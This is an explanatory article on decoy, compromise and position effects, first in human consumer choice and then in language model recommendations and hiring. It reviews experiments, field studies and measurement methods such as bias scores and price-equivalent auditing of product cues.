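# Decoy, compromise and position effects in language model recommendations

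## How other options affect people's choices, and how a language model picks one

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, recommend products, rank job candidates and pick out sources to cite. Their choices can depend on things that have little to do with the merit of any one option. Marketing researchers and psychologists have studied such influences in people for more than forty years. In the attraction effect, or decoy effect, an option becomes more likely to be chosen when another option that is plainly worse than it is added. In the compromise effect, an option becomes more likely to be chosen because a new, more extreme option has put it in the middle. Both are context effects, which are changes in the choice between two options caused by the other options on offer. A position effect is a change in the choice caused only by where the options appear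 in a list or on a page.

### Two beers and a third

A shopper is choosing between two six-packs of beer and knows only the price of each and its average score out of 100 in a blind tasting. One costs $1.80 and scores 50, and the other costs $2.60 and scores 70. Some people will save the 80 cents and others will pay for the better beer, and neither choice is a mistake. In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) asked what happens when the shopper is also offered a third beer that costs $1.80 and scores 40.

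The added beer costs as much as the $1.80 beer and tastes worse. This makes it a dominated option, meaning one that is no better than another on any attribute and worse on at least one. The $2.60 beer does not dominate it, because it costs more. The three beers form the choice set, the options a chooser sees at one time. The $1.80 beer, with a score of 50, is the target, the option the addition is meant to help. The $2.60 beer is its competitor, and the added beer is the decoy. Hardly anyone has a reason to buy the decoy, so a shopper who ignored it would choose as before. The attraction effect is the share the target still gains when the decoy is added. Later work on language models often expresses this gain as a bias score (the target's share with the decoy minus its share without).

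Suppose the third beer costs $3.40 and scores 90 instead. Neither of the other beers dominates it, and 20 more points of quality still cost 80 cents, so some shoppers may well want it. But the $2.60 beer is now the middle option rather than the expensive one. If that makes a shopper more likely to choose it over the $1.80 beer, the shopper has shown a compromise effect.

### The two rules these effects can break

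Most mathematical models of choice assume regularity, which means that adding an option cannot raise the probability of choosing an existing one. If P(*x*; *A*) is the probability of choosing *x* from a set *A*, and *A* lies inside a larger set *B*, then P(*x*; *A*) ≥ P(*x*; *B*) for every *x* in *A*. A stricter rule, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, says that adding an option does not change the ratio between the probabilities of any two existing options, so P(*x*; *A*) / P(*y*; *A*) = P(*x*; *B*) / P(*y*; *B*). Independence implies regularity because, with the ratios fixed, any probability the new option gains comes from all the existing options in proportion to their original probabilities.

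Kruis, Maris and colleagues (2019), in *The physics of (ir)rational choice*, describe an experiment by Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky in which one group chose between $6 and a nice pen. In that group, 36% chose the pen and 64% chose the cash. A second group could also choose a less attractive pen, which only 2% did, while 46% chose the nice pen and 52% chose the cash. The nice pen's share was ten percentage points higher with the extra option, which violates regularity. The result also violates independence, because the ratio of nice pen to cash rose from about 0.56 to 0.88.

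Their camera example gives a different result. People split about evenly between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one. When an expensive camera was added, the mid-priced one kept about 50 percent of the choices, and the other two got about 25 percent each. Neither original camera gained share, so the result is consistent with regularity. It violates independence, however, because the ratio of mid-priced to cheap choices rose from 1:1 to 2:1. Under independence, the two original cameras would have kept equal shares of 37.5 percent each. A stronger compromise effect, in which the middle option's share rises, would violate regularity too.

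A violation of regularity is more informative than a violation of independence. People have different tastes, and a group can violate independence even if each person consistently picks what they like best. Kruis and colleagues give an example from the economist Gérard Debreu. Three in five listeners choose a Debussy recording over a Beethoven symphony, and then a second, equally good recording of the same symphony is added. Under independence, Debussy's share would have to fall to three in seven. It is much more natural to expect Debussy to stay at three in five while the two Beethoven recordings share the rest. But regularity must hold in any group of consistent choosers, so something other than differences in taste must explain the extra pen buyers.

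Debreu's example also shows why the compromise effect surprised people. A new option usually reduces the share of whichever option it most resembles. An expensive camera resembles the mid-priced one more than the cheap one, so adding it should have reduced the mid-priced camera's share the most.

### The laboratory record

Huber and colleagues tested 153 business students on cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic film and television sets, each with two numerical attributes. The decoy's position varied between students, so each option could be the target for some and the competitor for others. The target's share was higher with a decoy than without one in 18 of 24 comparisons, and the average gain was about 9 percentage points. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. The average change was 2 points for lotteries and 16 for television sets. The decoy itself received only about 2% of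 choices, so the result is hard to attribute to a change in what people wanted to buy.

When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the effect was much smaller: the target's share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without it. Huber and colleagues attributed this to students repeating their earlier answers. Whether or not they are right, the size of the effect depends a good deal on whether the comparison is between people or within one person.

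The decoy's position also matters. A beer at $1.80 with a score of 40 extends the range of quality downwards, and the competitor's lead of 20 points may look smaller against a range of 30 than against a range of 20. Decoys of this type raised the target's share of choices by 13 points. A decoy at $2.20 with a score of 50, which adds a price level between the two original beers, raised it by only 4. But extending the range further, with a beer that scored 30, worked no better than the milder version, so range probably isn't the whole explanation. Another possible explanation is that people compare options in pairs. It is easy to see that the target beats the decoy, while any comparison with the competitor takes thought, so a chooser who counts wins or wants to save effort will end up with the target.

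Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed one explanation for both effects. People who are unsure what they prefer look for a choice they can defend, to themselves or others. "It is better than that one" is a good defence because it holds however much weight a critic gives to price or quality. Simonson used the same reasoning to predict the compromise effect before testing for it. A middle option is easy to defend as a bit of both, and it is the safest choice when one does not know what the critic likes. Adding an option that puts an existing one in the middle makes that one more appealing but may also draw some people away from it, so its total share could rise or fall, but it should gain relative to its old rival. Simonson found that options did tend to gain when they moved to the middle, and that both effects tended to be stronger in students who expected to justify their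 choices to others.

A different explanation of the compromise effect comes from Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*. If people weigh the disadvantages of an option more heavily than its advantages, then extreme options do badly, because each has one large disadvantage, and the middle option has only small ones. They named this extremeness aversion. They also took trouble over realism, giving students pictures and descriptions from a shop catalogue. In one test, 43% chose a Panasonic microwave oven at 35% off over a cheaper Emerson with the same discount. With a larger Panasonic at only 10% off in the set, the first Panasonic went up to 60%. The students had looked through all the ovens beforehand, so the third oven could not have told them anything new about the market. (Strictly, the larger oven was unattractive without being dominated, and each group had only 60 people.)

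### The dispute of 2014

After three decades of such results, the decoy effect was a standard topic in marketing textbooks. Two groups then looked for it with less artificial material. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, pointed out that people choose a television by looking at the screens in a shop, not by comparing "7.3, $390" with "8.8, $610". Frederick and colleagues knew of only five studies that had found the effect with options that were not highly stylized. Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino (2024), in *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments*, counted how often the effect appeared in Frederick and colleagues' own experiments. It appeared in four of five cases where numbers described the options, but only twice with pictures, verbal descriptions or a drink to taste. In some experiments the decoy made the target less popular.

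Yang and Lynn, publishing in the same journal that year, ran 91 choice scenarios. Kato and colleagues report that 12% produced a significant attraction effect. The rate was 24% for scenarios with purely numerical attributes and 4% for those with pictures or words. Even among the numerical scenarios, about three in four showed no significant effect, which is hard to reconcile with a robust bias. People often cite the gap between the two rates as proof that the effect depends on numerical attributes.

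Huber, Payne and Puto replied, and Simonson replied separately. Lang (2026), in a review of the field titled *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, describes their main objection, which is that the effect has preconditions that some of the 2014 experiments did not meet. Choosers must be able to see that the target dominates the decoy, and the decoy must not be repellent in itself. Lang adds that the critics made their materials more realistic in one respect but not in others, since their participants did not spend money. The objection is a persuasive explanation of why some of the replications failed. But it also makes the effect harder to use, because the researchers concede that a decoy works only when it is easy to recognize as inferior and is still a serious candidate.

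Lang counted 460 tests of context effects in 30 leading marketing journals, including 169 of attraction and 134 of compromise. Participants paid for what they chose and took it home in only 7% of the tests, and seven tests took place in a real shop or other natural setting. The studies Lang cites found a larger attraction effect when people paid, and mostly a smaller compromise effect. In one experiment, the attraction effect was strongest when the decoy came first, the target second and the competitor third. If an experiment always lists the options in the same order, researchers can therefore mistake a position effect for an attraction effect, or the reverse. The usual precaution is counterbalancing, which gives each option every position equally often.

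### Three tests in real markets

Three recent studies tested for the attraction effect among people who were spending their own money or actually shopping: Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*; Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues (2022), *No evidence of attraction effect among recommended options*; and the paper by Kato and colleagues, which reports a new experiment and covers the older literature. The studies used different designs, and their results disagree.

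| Study | Setting | What varied | Random assignment | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devine and colleagues | 3.6 million wine purchases at a UK grocery chain | Which other wines the store sold that day | No | Which of two popular wines people bought | Shift of roughly 1% towards the dominating wine |
| Rafai and colleagues | 146,851 searches on a flight comparison site | Whether the site highlighted a dominated flight | Yes | Click through to a seller | No general effect |
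| Kato and colleagues | 3,952 creators on a Japanese subscription service | Whether the creator got an email suggesting a decoy plan | Yes | Monthly sales | Higher sales, but clearly so only for mid-sized sellers |

The wine study is the largest and the least controlled. Devine and colleagues picked 20 pairs of popular wines, one cheaper and one better rated, that sold about equally well overall. Sales within a pair tilted slightly towards a wine when it was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the other wines in the store. The tilt grew with the proportion of other wines that the favoured one dominated, but frequent wine buyers showed almost none. The estimate is uncertain partly because the quality scores came from Vivino, an app where drinkers rate wines, and shoppers may not have known them. The researchers also had to infer which wines were on the shelf from that day's purchases,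 so the data omit any wine so poor that nobody bought it, which would be the purest sort of decoy.

Every user of the flight site saw a panel at the top of the results with the cheapest and the fastest itinerary. For some users the panel also included a decoy, a third flight that one of the two dominated. About 17% of users selected a flight, whether or not the panel included a decoy. Among users who saw one, almost equal shares chose the flight it was meant to help and the competing flight, about 2% each, and a Bayesian test favoured "no difference" by roughly 39 to 1. Rafai and colleagues also split the searches by device, price, list length and other variables. One subgroup, trips more than four weeks ahead, showed a small effect (2.26% against 1.72%). About one result of that strength would be expected by chance in a dozen such comparisons, and trips at shorter notice showed a slight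 difference in the opposite direction.

This null result is strong, but the treatment was rather weak. The site only drew attention to the dominated flight, which was already in a list of 38 itineraries on average. Flights also differ in airline and departure time, so a slower and more expensive flight may still suit some people better. It is unclear whether users noticed any dominance at all.

The subscription service comes closest to the textbook case. Creators there sell monthly plans to their fans. A typical page might offer a basic plan at 300 yen, one with more benefits at 500, and a third at 1,000 with the same benefits as the 500-yen plan, which is easy to see when the three are side by side. Kato and colleagues emailed a random set of creators to suggest adding such a plan. Only 4.4% did, compared with 0.9% of those who got no email, so the estimated effect on sales depends on a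 difference of 3.5 percentage points. Across all creators, that effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054). It was clear for the middle half of sellers by prior sales (p = 0.005), but the study found no effect at the top or the bottom.

The paper puts the gain for that middle group at 5.7%, but this looks like a misreading of a coefficient of 5.75 on a logarithmic scale, which taken literally would multiply sales more than 300 times. The direction of the effect may be right, but the estimate of its size is unusable. It is also puzzling that the extra sales came from more subscribers and not from more money per subscriber, because an attraction effect should move people from the cheap plan to the more expensive one. There is better evidence for that shift from ordinary pages on the same service, where new subscribers favoured the target plan more when the page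 included a decoy. However, the creators of those pages had chosen to add the decoy themselves, so other differences between the pages may explain the result.

The results of the three studies fit the 2014 reply fairly well. The effect looks clearest where there are few options and the dominance is obvious, faint on a crowded shelf, and absent in a long list of flights. But the studies also differ in many other ways, so they cannot establish that these conditions explain the pattern.

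### How a language model turns a prompt into a choice

A language model never sees a shelf. Somebody, or some piece of software, writes the options out as text, for instance "A: $1.80, quality 50. B: $2.60, quality 70. C: $1.80, quality 40", followed by a request to answer with one letter. The instructions, the options and the request form a single sequence, which the software cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). A neural network processes the sequence and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

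P(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that makes the output more predictable when low and more varied when high. The software then takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. If that token is "A", the model has chosen the cheap beer.

A researcher with access to the model's probabilities can read them directly instead of sampling answers. For example, the model might give 0.55 to "A", 0.40 to "B" and 0.01 to "C", with the remaining 0.04 spread over other ways of starting an answer. Dividing the first three by their sum, 0.96, gives choice shares of about 57%, 42% and 1%. A researcher without that access can give the model the same prompt many times and count the answers. Counting is also the practical method when a model writes out its reasoning first, because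 the final letter depends on that reasoning, which can differ between runs. If the answer is a product name within a passage of prose, a person or a program has to find the name and match it to an option.

The formula has the same form as the classic choice model that obeys independence of irrelevant alternatives. Adding a beer would leave the ratio between the other two beers' probabilities unchanged if each option had a fixed score. But the network computes the scores from the entire sequence, so a new line about beer C can change the scores of "A" and "B" by different amounts. The design therefore doesn't guarantee independence, or even regularity. The order of the options may also matter, because the same three beers listed in reverse are a different input. The option label, the letter or number that names an option, also influences the score. Only experiments can show whether a given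 model has any of these effects.

How much a changed score matters depends on what the model is used for. A ranking model receives a query and a set of candidates and returns the candidates in order. Some rankers read the whole list at once, and others compare two candidates at a time. Others score each candidate in a separate prompt, which prevents context effects on the score because the prompt doesn't include the other candidates. A chat assistant usually gives its recommendation to a person in prose. It may also assemble the choice set itself, from a web search or from what it learned in training, so the user sometimes never learns which options were in the set. The user still makes the purchase and can look elsewhere first.

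An agent is a model connected to tools that let it open pages, click and pay. It receives its options as the text or image of a shopping page, along with the page's layout, badges and advertisements, and its output is an order. If the agent is set to buy without asking, no person compares the options before it spends the money.

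## How the effects are measured in language models

### A decoy test, step by step

A decoy test gives a model the same decision with and without the decoy and compares how often it picks the target. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, ran such tests on two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, acting as recruiters for six jobs. For a nursing job, the control set had a target with 3 years of experience in clinical decision-making and 6 in patient care, and a competitor with 6 years in clinical decision-making and 3 in patient care. The treatment set added a decoy with 2 years in clinical decision-making and 5 in patient care, which was less than the target on both skills but more than the competitor on patient care. The prompt described the two skills as equally important and asked for a single-letter answer.

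Mirrored qualifications should leave a recruiter indifferent between the target and the competitor, but a few of the models' probabilities in the control sets were not close to one half. A test therefore has to measure the starting probability rather than assume it is one half.

Valkanova and Yordanov tested all six possible orders of the three candidates, because a single order can exaggerate the decoy's effect. For the nurse job, GPT-4 chose the target almost every time when the decoy was listed first, the competitor second and the target last. When the decoy was removed and the other two stayed in the same order, GPT-4 almost never chose the target. A researcher who had used only that order would have reported a nearly total reversal of preference, far more than the average over all six orders supports.

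### Getting from words to choice shares

The GPT-3.5 model in this study returned the log probabilities of the 100 most likely next tokens. Valkanova and Yordanov added up the probabilities of tokens that stood for the same candidate, such as "A" and "a", rescaled the totals to sum to one, and averaged them over the candidate orders. GPT-4 did not return probabilities, so they sampled 100 answers per order at temperature 1, or 600 in all, and counted how often each candidate was chosen.

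Reading choices from token probabilities works only if the model would have answered with just a letter. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick a number from a range, measured the total probability on valid answers. For numbers up to 30, this total ranged from 0.21 to almost 1 in the instruction-tuned conditions kept for analysis, but was below 0.0001 in one discarded condition. Rescaling the valid answers' probabilities to sum to 1 would produce normal-looking choice shares even in that condition. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with the answers that instruction-tuned models wrote, and found that the first token was a very poor guide to the written answer. The first token was also more sensitive to the format of the prompt.

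Sampling has a different weakness, which is that a hundred samples of one prompt may all give the same answer. Most of the variation among 600 samples then comes from the six orders. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose options with stated probabilities, such as 70% and 30%, but GPT-4o settled on a single option. The gap between its two highest token scores ranged from 3.75 to more than 16, and at temperature 1 even a gap of 3.75 makes the leading answer about 43 times as likely as the next. In the hiring test, GPT-4's probabilities within an order were also often close to zero or one.

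Base models need another method because they may continue with more questions instead of answering. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) computed how likely each permitted answer was as a continuation of the prompt. It then corrected for how likely the same words were after "Answer:" alone, so that a phrase that is likely in any context would not count as a product preference.

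### A score of −1/6 without any decoy effect

Itzhak and colleagues also supplied the usual formula for the bias score introduced earlier:

Bias score = (target choices with decoy / trials with decoy) − (target choices without decoy / trials without decoy)

Scores can range from −1 to 1. Itzhak and colleagues interpret zero as no bias and a negative score as a bias opposite to the human one, but this interpretation is wrong for some models.

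A model that ignores the products and always picks the last option gets a negative bias score, even when the order of the options is counterbalanced. With two options, the target is last in one of the two orders, so the model chooses it 1/2 of the time. With three options, the target is last in two of the six orders, so the model chooses it 1/3 of the time. The bias score is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, or about −0.17, although the decoy has not influenced the model. A model that always picks the first option, or picks at random, gets the same score. The score is negative because the choices are shared among three options instead of two.

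DaVinci, the base version of GPT-3, scored −0.15 when the target was the more expensive product and −0.17 when it was the cheaper one. Itzhak and colleagues report that it picked the last option almost every time, which alone would produce about these scores. A base model's score can therefore rise after instruction tuning merely because its choices have started to depend on the content of the options.

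The same arithmetic can hide a real effect. Suppose a model answers by position in a share *q* of trials, and in the rest it considers the products and shows an attraction effect of 10 percentage points. Its expected score is 0.10 × (1 − *q*) − *q*/6, which is zero when *q* is 3/8. A researcher would then measure no attraction effect, even though there is one in the other 5/8 of trials.

A simple alternative is to leave choices of the decoy out of the count:

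Relative share of the target = target / (target + competitor)

For the model that always picks the last option, the relative share is 1/2 in pairs and also in triples, where the target and the competitor are last equally often. In the mixed example, if the model starts out evenly divided and picks the decoy only when answering by position, the relative share rises from 0.50 to 0.57, which shows the effect.

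### Which rule each measure tests

The relative share and the bias score test different rules. Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022) explain in *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making* that a change in the relative share violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, whereas regularity concerns the target's share of all choices. A positive bias score therefore violates regularity. In the camera experiment described earlier, the mid-priced camera had a bias score of zero, but its relative share rose from 1/2 to 2/3. The bias score is the right measure for testing whether a decoy wins the target extra customers. The relative share fits the compromise effect better, because the option added there is a serious choice and takes customers of its own.

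Katsimpokis and colleagues favour a design that never presents options A and B on their own as a pair. Both options appear in two sets of three, one with a decoy for A and one with a decoy for B, so the number of options never changes. The design can still test regularity, which requires that A's share in the first set and B's share in the second be no higher than their shares would be in the pair. Those pair shares add up to one, so the target's average share across the two sets can exceed 1/2 only if regularity fails. Choosing by position pulls that average towards 1/3, so the test may miss an effect but will not produce a false positive.

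The two triples need equal weight. Katsimpokis and colleagues give the example of a person who picks the target 30 times and the competitor 20 times in one triple, and the target 10 times and the competitor 15 times in the other. The target's relative shares are 0.60 and 0.40, which average 0.50 and show no effect. Adding the counts first gives 40 out of 75, or 0.53, which wrongly suggests a context effect. When they reanalysed five experiments with people, the two methods led to different conclusions in 4 of 15 cases, none of which involved the attraction effect. The same error could arise with a language model if it refuses to answer more often in one triple than in the other.

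Another reason to prefer two triples is that language models seem to violate independence whichever option is added. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested models on six rules of consistent choice and found that they followed independence least well. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a survey question about the importance of family. With "not at all important" on the list, a model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". Removing that answer, which had received almost no probability, might change the figures to 75% and 15%. The study treats this as a violation of independence, but it also violates regularity, because adding the answer raises "very important" by nine points. No option in the example is a decoy in the usual sense.

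Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, measured this sort of instability in Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for every option and generates no text. Jev sorted messages, such as requests from bank customers, into categories. For each message, they computed the log odds of the right category against the strongest wrong one, then added a third category and recorded how much the log odds changed.

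Two identical calls to Jev usually give slightly different probabilities, so the odds would appear to move even if the extra category had no effect. Rajput and colleagues therefore ran every set twice. They squared the change seen when the category was added, then subtracted half the sum of the squared differences between repeats, which is what noise alone would contribute on average. After this correction, every type of added category still shifted the log odds, typically by 0.20 to 0.52, including an unrelated news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability. A shift of 0.3 would move a probability of 0.70 down to about 0.63 or up to about 0.76.

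None of those categories was a dominated option, and the task had right answers, so the experiment cannot establish an attraction effect. But given its results, a shift after adding a decoy is weak evidence of an attraction effect until the researcher shows that the shift favours the target and that it reverses when the other option dominates the decoy.

### Labels, ceilings and refusals

*PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that answered 50 multiple-choice questions and chose D for 22 of them. D was always the last option, so the developers could not tell whether the system favoured the letter or the last position.

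Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, separated preference for a letter from preference for a position in 20 models. In one version of the test they shuffled the letters, so that B could label an option anywhere in the list. In another they removed the letters and had the model choose among the option texts. They measured how much a model's success at finding the right answer varied with that answer's letter. For GPT-3.5 on a large set of exam questions, the variation was 5.5 points in the standard format, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters. They concluded that a preference for certain letters was the main cause, and that the remaining preference for position varied irregularly between models.

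*Prism-1* (2026) found the opposite in two newer open models, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B. Relabeling the options without moving them changed 9.1% of Gemma's answers and 14.0% of Qwen's. Moving the options while keeping their letters changed 12.0% and 22.7%, at least as many as a full shuffle did. The tasks and methods differ from those used in 2023, so this may not be a trend. But it does mean that findings about letters on exam questions should not be applied to shopping pages, where options have positions but no letters.

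A decoy test can balance the effects of position and letter, without separating them, by moving the option texts through all the lettered places. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) goes further for pairs of options. It uses both orders equally often, draws the letters at random and words the prompt in four ways. Testing every order soon requires many prompts, because four options have 24 orders and ten have more than 3.6 million. Zheng and colleagues instead use rotations, which put each option in each place once. This is risky in a decoy test with three options, because the attraction effect in people may depend on whether the decoy comes directly before or directly after the target. The rotations of target, competitor, decoy put the decoy directly before the target twice and never directly after it.

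The score can also mislead when a model already chooses the target almost every time. In the control condition of Itzhak and colleagues, Flan-T5-XXL, an instruction-tuned Google model, chose the more expensive product almost 100% of the time, which left almost no room for a decoy to raise that share. Its score was −0.18 because it switched to the decoy, which was even more expensive. A reader who saw only the score might conclude that the model resists decoys, when it had actually chosen a plainly worse option. Studies should always report the decoy's share of choices alongside the score.

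Models sometimes decline to choose, as GPT-4 did in some of the trials run by Itzhak and colleagues. The researchers then put an unrelated worked example before each question, such as a choice between a white and a black shirt. Counting refusals in the total lowers the target's share, and if the model refuses more often with the decoy than without it, the difference looks like a negative decoy effect. Excluding refusals avoids this but restricts the result to the questions the model answered.

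### Price-equivalent auditing

A share cannot rise above 100%, so it cannot rank influences that all win nearly every time. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, get round this by measuring influence in money. Their main subject is the cue, a sentence that a seller adds to a product description, such as "Recommended by audio experts." The model sees two products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and specifications, one of them with the cue, and must recommend the left or the right one. The researchers then raise the price of the cued product until the model picks it only half the time. That extra price is the cue's price-equivalent. If *S*(*g*) is the share choosing the cued product when it costs *g* percent more than the other, then

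price-equivalent = the smallest *g* for which *S*(*g*) ≤ 1/2

The extra price on the cued product takes eight values from 0 to 26%, and each pair of products gets 24 trials at each value. The cue is on each product equally often, and the cued product is first in half of the trials. To estimate the price-equivalent, the researchers interpolate between the two values on either side of the point where the model stops preferring the cued product. If the model still prefers that product at 26%, the result is only a lower bound. If the model avoids it even at equal prices, the price-equivalent is zero or less.

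The main audit has 113,472 trials on seven models, run between June and September 2026. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, received the full set of cues. Its results for headphones include these:

| Sentence on the cued product | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 100% | 21.4% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 100% | 19.8% |
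| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% |
| The same, with a neutral sentence of equal length on the rival | at least 95% | 10.6% |
| A note that each unit has a printed serial number | 99% | 2.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 70% | 1.3% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" on the rival | 72% | 22.3% |

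Six of these conditions win at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but their price-equivalents range from 1.6% to 21.4%. On $130 headphones, the claim about 10,000 customers offsets about $17. Ranking cues by choice rate can also put them in the wrong order. For example, low stock wins more often at equal prices than the "9 out of 10" wording, but its price-equivalent is about a fourteenth as large.

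The serial number gives a buyer no reason to prefer the product, yet the product still wins 99% of the time because the two products are otherwise tied and any difference can decide the choice. Decoy tests also usually start from a near-tie, since researchers deliberately balance the target against the competitor. A large jump in the target's share may therefore reflect a small influence. Buecheler and colleagues did not measure the effect of decoys in terms of price, but their method would work for this as long as the target still dominates the decoy at the higher price.

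Further tests suggest that GPT-4o responded to the meaning of the cues and not just to the extra text. A neutral sentence compared with another neutral sentence was worth only 0.9%, and restating 25% as "1 in 4" was worth nothing. For coffee machines, a recommendation from coffee experts was worth 21.6%, compared with 1.9% for one from audio experts. When the researchers combined cues, they found no sign that one strengthened or weakened another, though the data don't rule out moderate interactions. They also picked the cue with the highest price-equivalent out of nine for each product. In fresh trials, these cues gained 13.3 percentage points over the average cue.

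### Comparing models, and the price of coming first

A cue can have a high price-equivalent because it is strong or because price has little effect on the model's choices. Buecheler and colleagues therefore ran trials with two identical products and no cue, raising the price of one. The same trials measure how much being listed first is worth, as the price premium at which the first product's share of choices falls to half.

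| Model | Picks the pricier of two identical products at +10% | Claim of 100,000 customers | Expert recommendation | First position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 21.4% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 8.0% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 15.1% | 14.0% | 3.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 8.7% | 4.0% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 14.0% | 8.4% | 14.0% |
| Nova Micro | 44% | over 110% | 1.9% | over 80% |
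| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | not measurable | not measurable | over 80% |

With identical products at the same price, all seven models chose the first one nearly every time. Being listed first offset a price difference of at most 3.2% for the four models that react most to price, and 14.0% for GPT-4o mini. Amazon's Nova Micro and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B barely react to price, and both kept choosing the first product even at an 80% premium. Nova Micro also kept choosing the product with the strongest customer claim at more than twice the price. This result is weak evidence of the claim's influence, and Buecheler and colleagues decline to rank the model on it.

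In a separate test of Jev, four cues won every trial at equal prices, but their price-equivalents for headphones ranged from 1.5% to 16.6%. The ceiling in win rates is therefore not limited to models that write text. Jev did respond differently to the cues, with a price-equivalent of 1.5% for the expert recommendation, compared with 19.8% on GPT-4o.

A share of 50% can mean either that a model is indifferent to the cue or that it always takes the first product, because the cued product comes first in half of the trials. Llama-3.1-8B took the first option in about 97% of trials, and its share for most cues at equal prices was 50% or 51%. When the researchers showed a model the two products as a picture, it took the first in every trial at equal prices, so they could not measure the effect of a better photograph. Splitting the trials by position distinguishes the two cases, because an indifferent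 model picks the cued product about half the time in either position, while a model that always takes the first product picks the cued one only when it comes first. The relative share in a decoy test needs the same check, since 1/2 is also consistent with a model whose choice does not depend on the content of the options.

Balancing the positions does not remove their influence from the price-equivalent either. On GPT-4o, the low-stock sentence had a price-equivalent of 6.1% when the cued product came first and 0.9% when it came second. The published figure of 1.6% is the crossing point of the curve averaged over both orders, not the average of the two price-equivalents, so it applies to a shop that shows each order half the time.

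### Many trials, few products

The 113,472 trials cover two product categories, headphones and coffee machines, with six pairs in each. Repeating a pair thousands of times gives a precise estimate of how a model treats that pair, but doesn't show how it would treat other pairs. The price-equivalent of the claim of 10,000 customers ranged from 10.0% to more than 26% across the six headphone pairs. Buecheler and colleagues warn that their confidence intervals may be too narrow with so few pairs, and they caution against assuming the results hold for services such as travel. The hiring study has the same weakness, with 600 samples per condition from GPT-4 but only six jobs.

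The wording and format of the request also affect the measurements. Across four equivalent phrasings, GPT-4o's price-equivalent for the claim of 10,000 customers ranged from 10.2% to 17.7%, and under one phrasing this claim had a higher price-equivalent than the "9 out of 10" wording. With Jev, passing the same product details as structured data instead of plain text raised the claim's value from 2.0% to 10.8%. The researchers advise trusting the rough order of the cues and not the exact percentages.

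The study also dropped one model, Amazon's Nova Pro, because 21% of its replies did not name a product. The task is only a choice between two products on a single screen. Experiments with longer pages need other tools, such as the conditional logit model, which estimates the influence of position, price and other attributes together.

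## The attraction effect: adding a dominated option

Valkanova and Yordanov chose hiring for their decoy experiment partly because inferior candidates can enter a model's choice set by accident. Software that gathers candidates for the model may search broadly to avoid missing anyone, and so return weak matches. A database may also hold two CVs from the same person, in which case the older one, which lists less experience, is a decoy for the newer one. An applicant could also create such a decoy on purpose.

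### Two models and six jobs

The model's instructions were to act as an experienced and fair recruiter and to judge candidates only on their skills and experience. The prompt included a job, two necessary qualifications described as "EQUALLY important", and the requirement of a valid work permit. It then listed each candidate's two qualifications and permit status on one line.

For four of the jobs (full-stack developer, welder, house cleaner and nurse), both qualifications were years of experience. As in the nursing example in the previous section, the target had 3 years of the first and 6 of the second, the competitor 6 and 3, and the decoy 2 and 5. For the mechanical engineer and social psychologist jobs, the first qualification was a degree. The target had a PhD and 3 years of experience, the competitor a bachelor's degree and 6 years, and the decoy a master's degree and 2 years.

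Averaged over the candidate orders, GPT-3.5 favoured the target more in all six jobs when the decoy was present. GPT-4, in a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, did so in five. For the mechanical engineer job, the decoy made no significant difference. The average gain was larger for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5. Valkanova and Yordanov show the gains for each job only in charts.

The five GPT-4 results are significant at the 1% level, but that probably overstates their certainty, because the test treats the 600 answers per condition as independent although they come from only six prompts. The agreement between jobs and between models is more convincing than any single p-value, even if the jobs largely share the same numbers.

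The averages also obscure a reversal of the attraction effect. When the target came first, the competitor second and the decoy last, GPT-3.5 consistently chose the target less often with the decoy than without it. The sample prompt in Valkanova and Yordanov's paper uses this order.

### Where the decoy has to be

In a second experiment, Valkanova and Yordanov kept the target and the competitor fixed and gave the third candidate every combination of experience, from 1 to 8 years, and education, from a certificate to a postdoc. For each job and model, they mapped which third candidates help the target and which help the competitor. The table gives an example from each main region of the map for the nursing job.

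| Third candidate | Years of decision-making, patient care | Work permit | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than the target on both skills, but not than the competitor | 2, 5 | Yes | Helps the target |
| Worse than the competitor on both skills, but not than the target | 5, 2 | Yes | Helps the competitor |
| Worse than both on both skills | 2, 2 | Yes | Little change |
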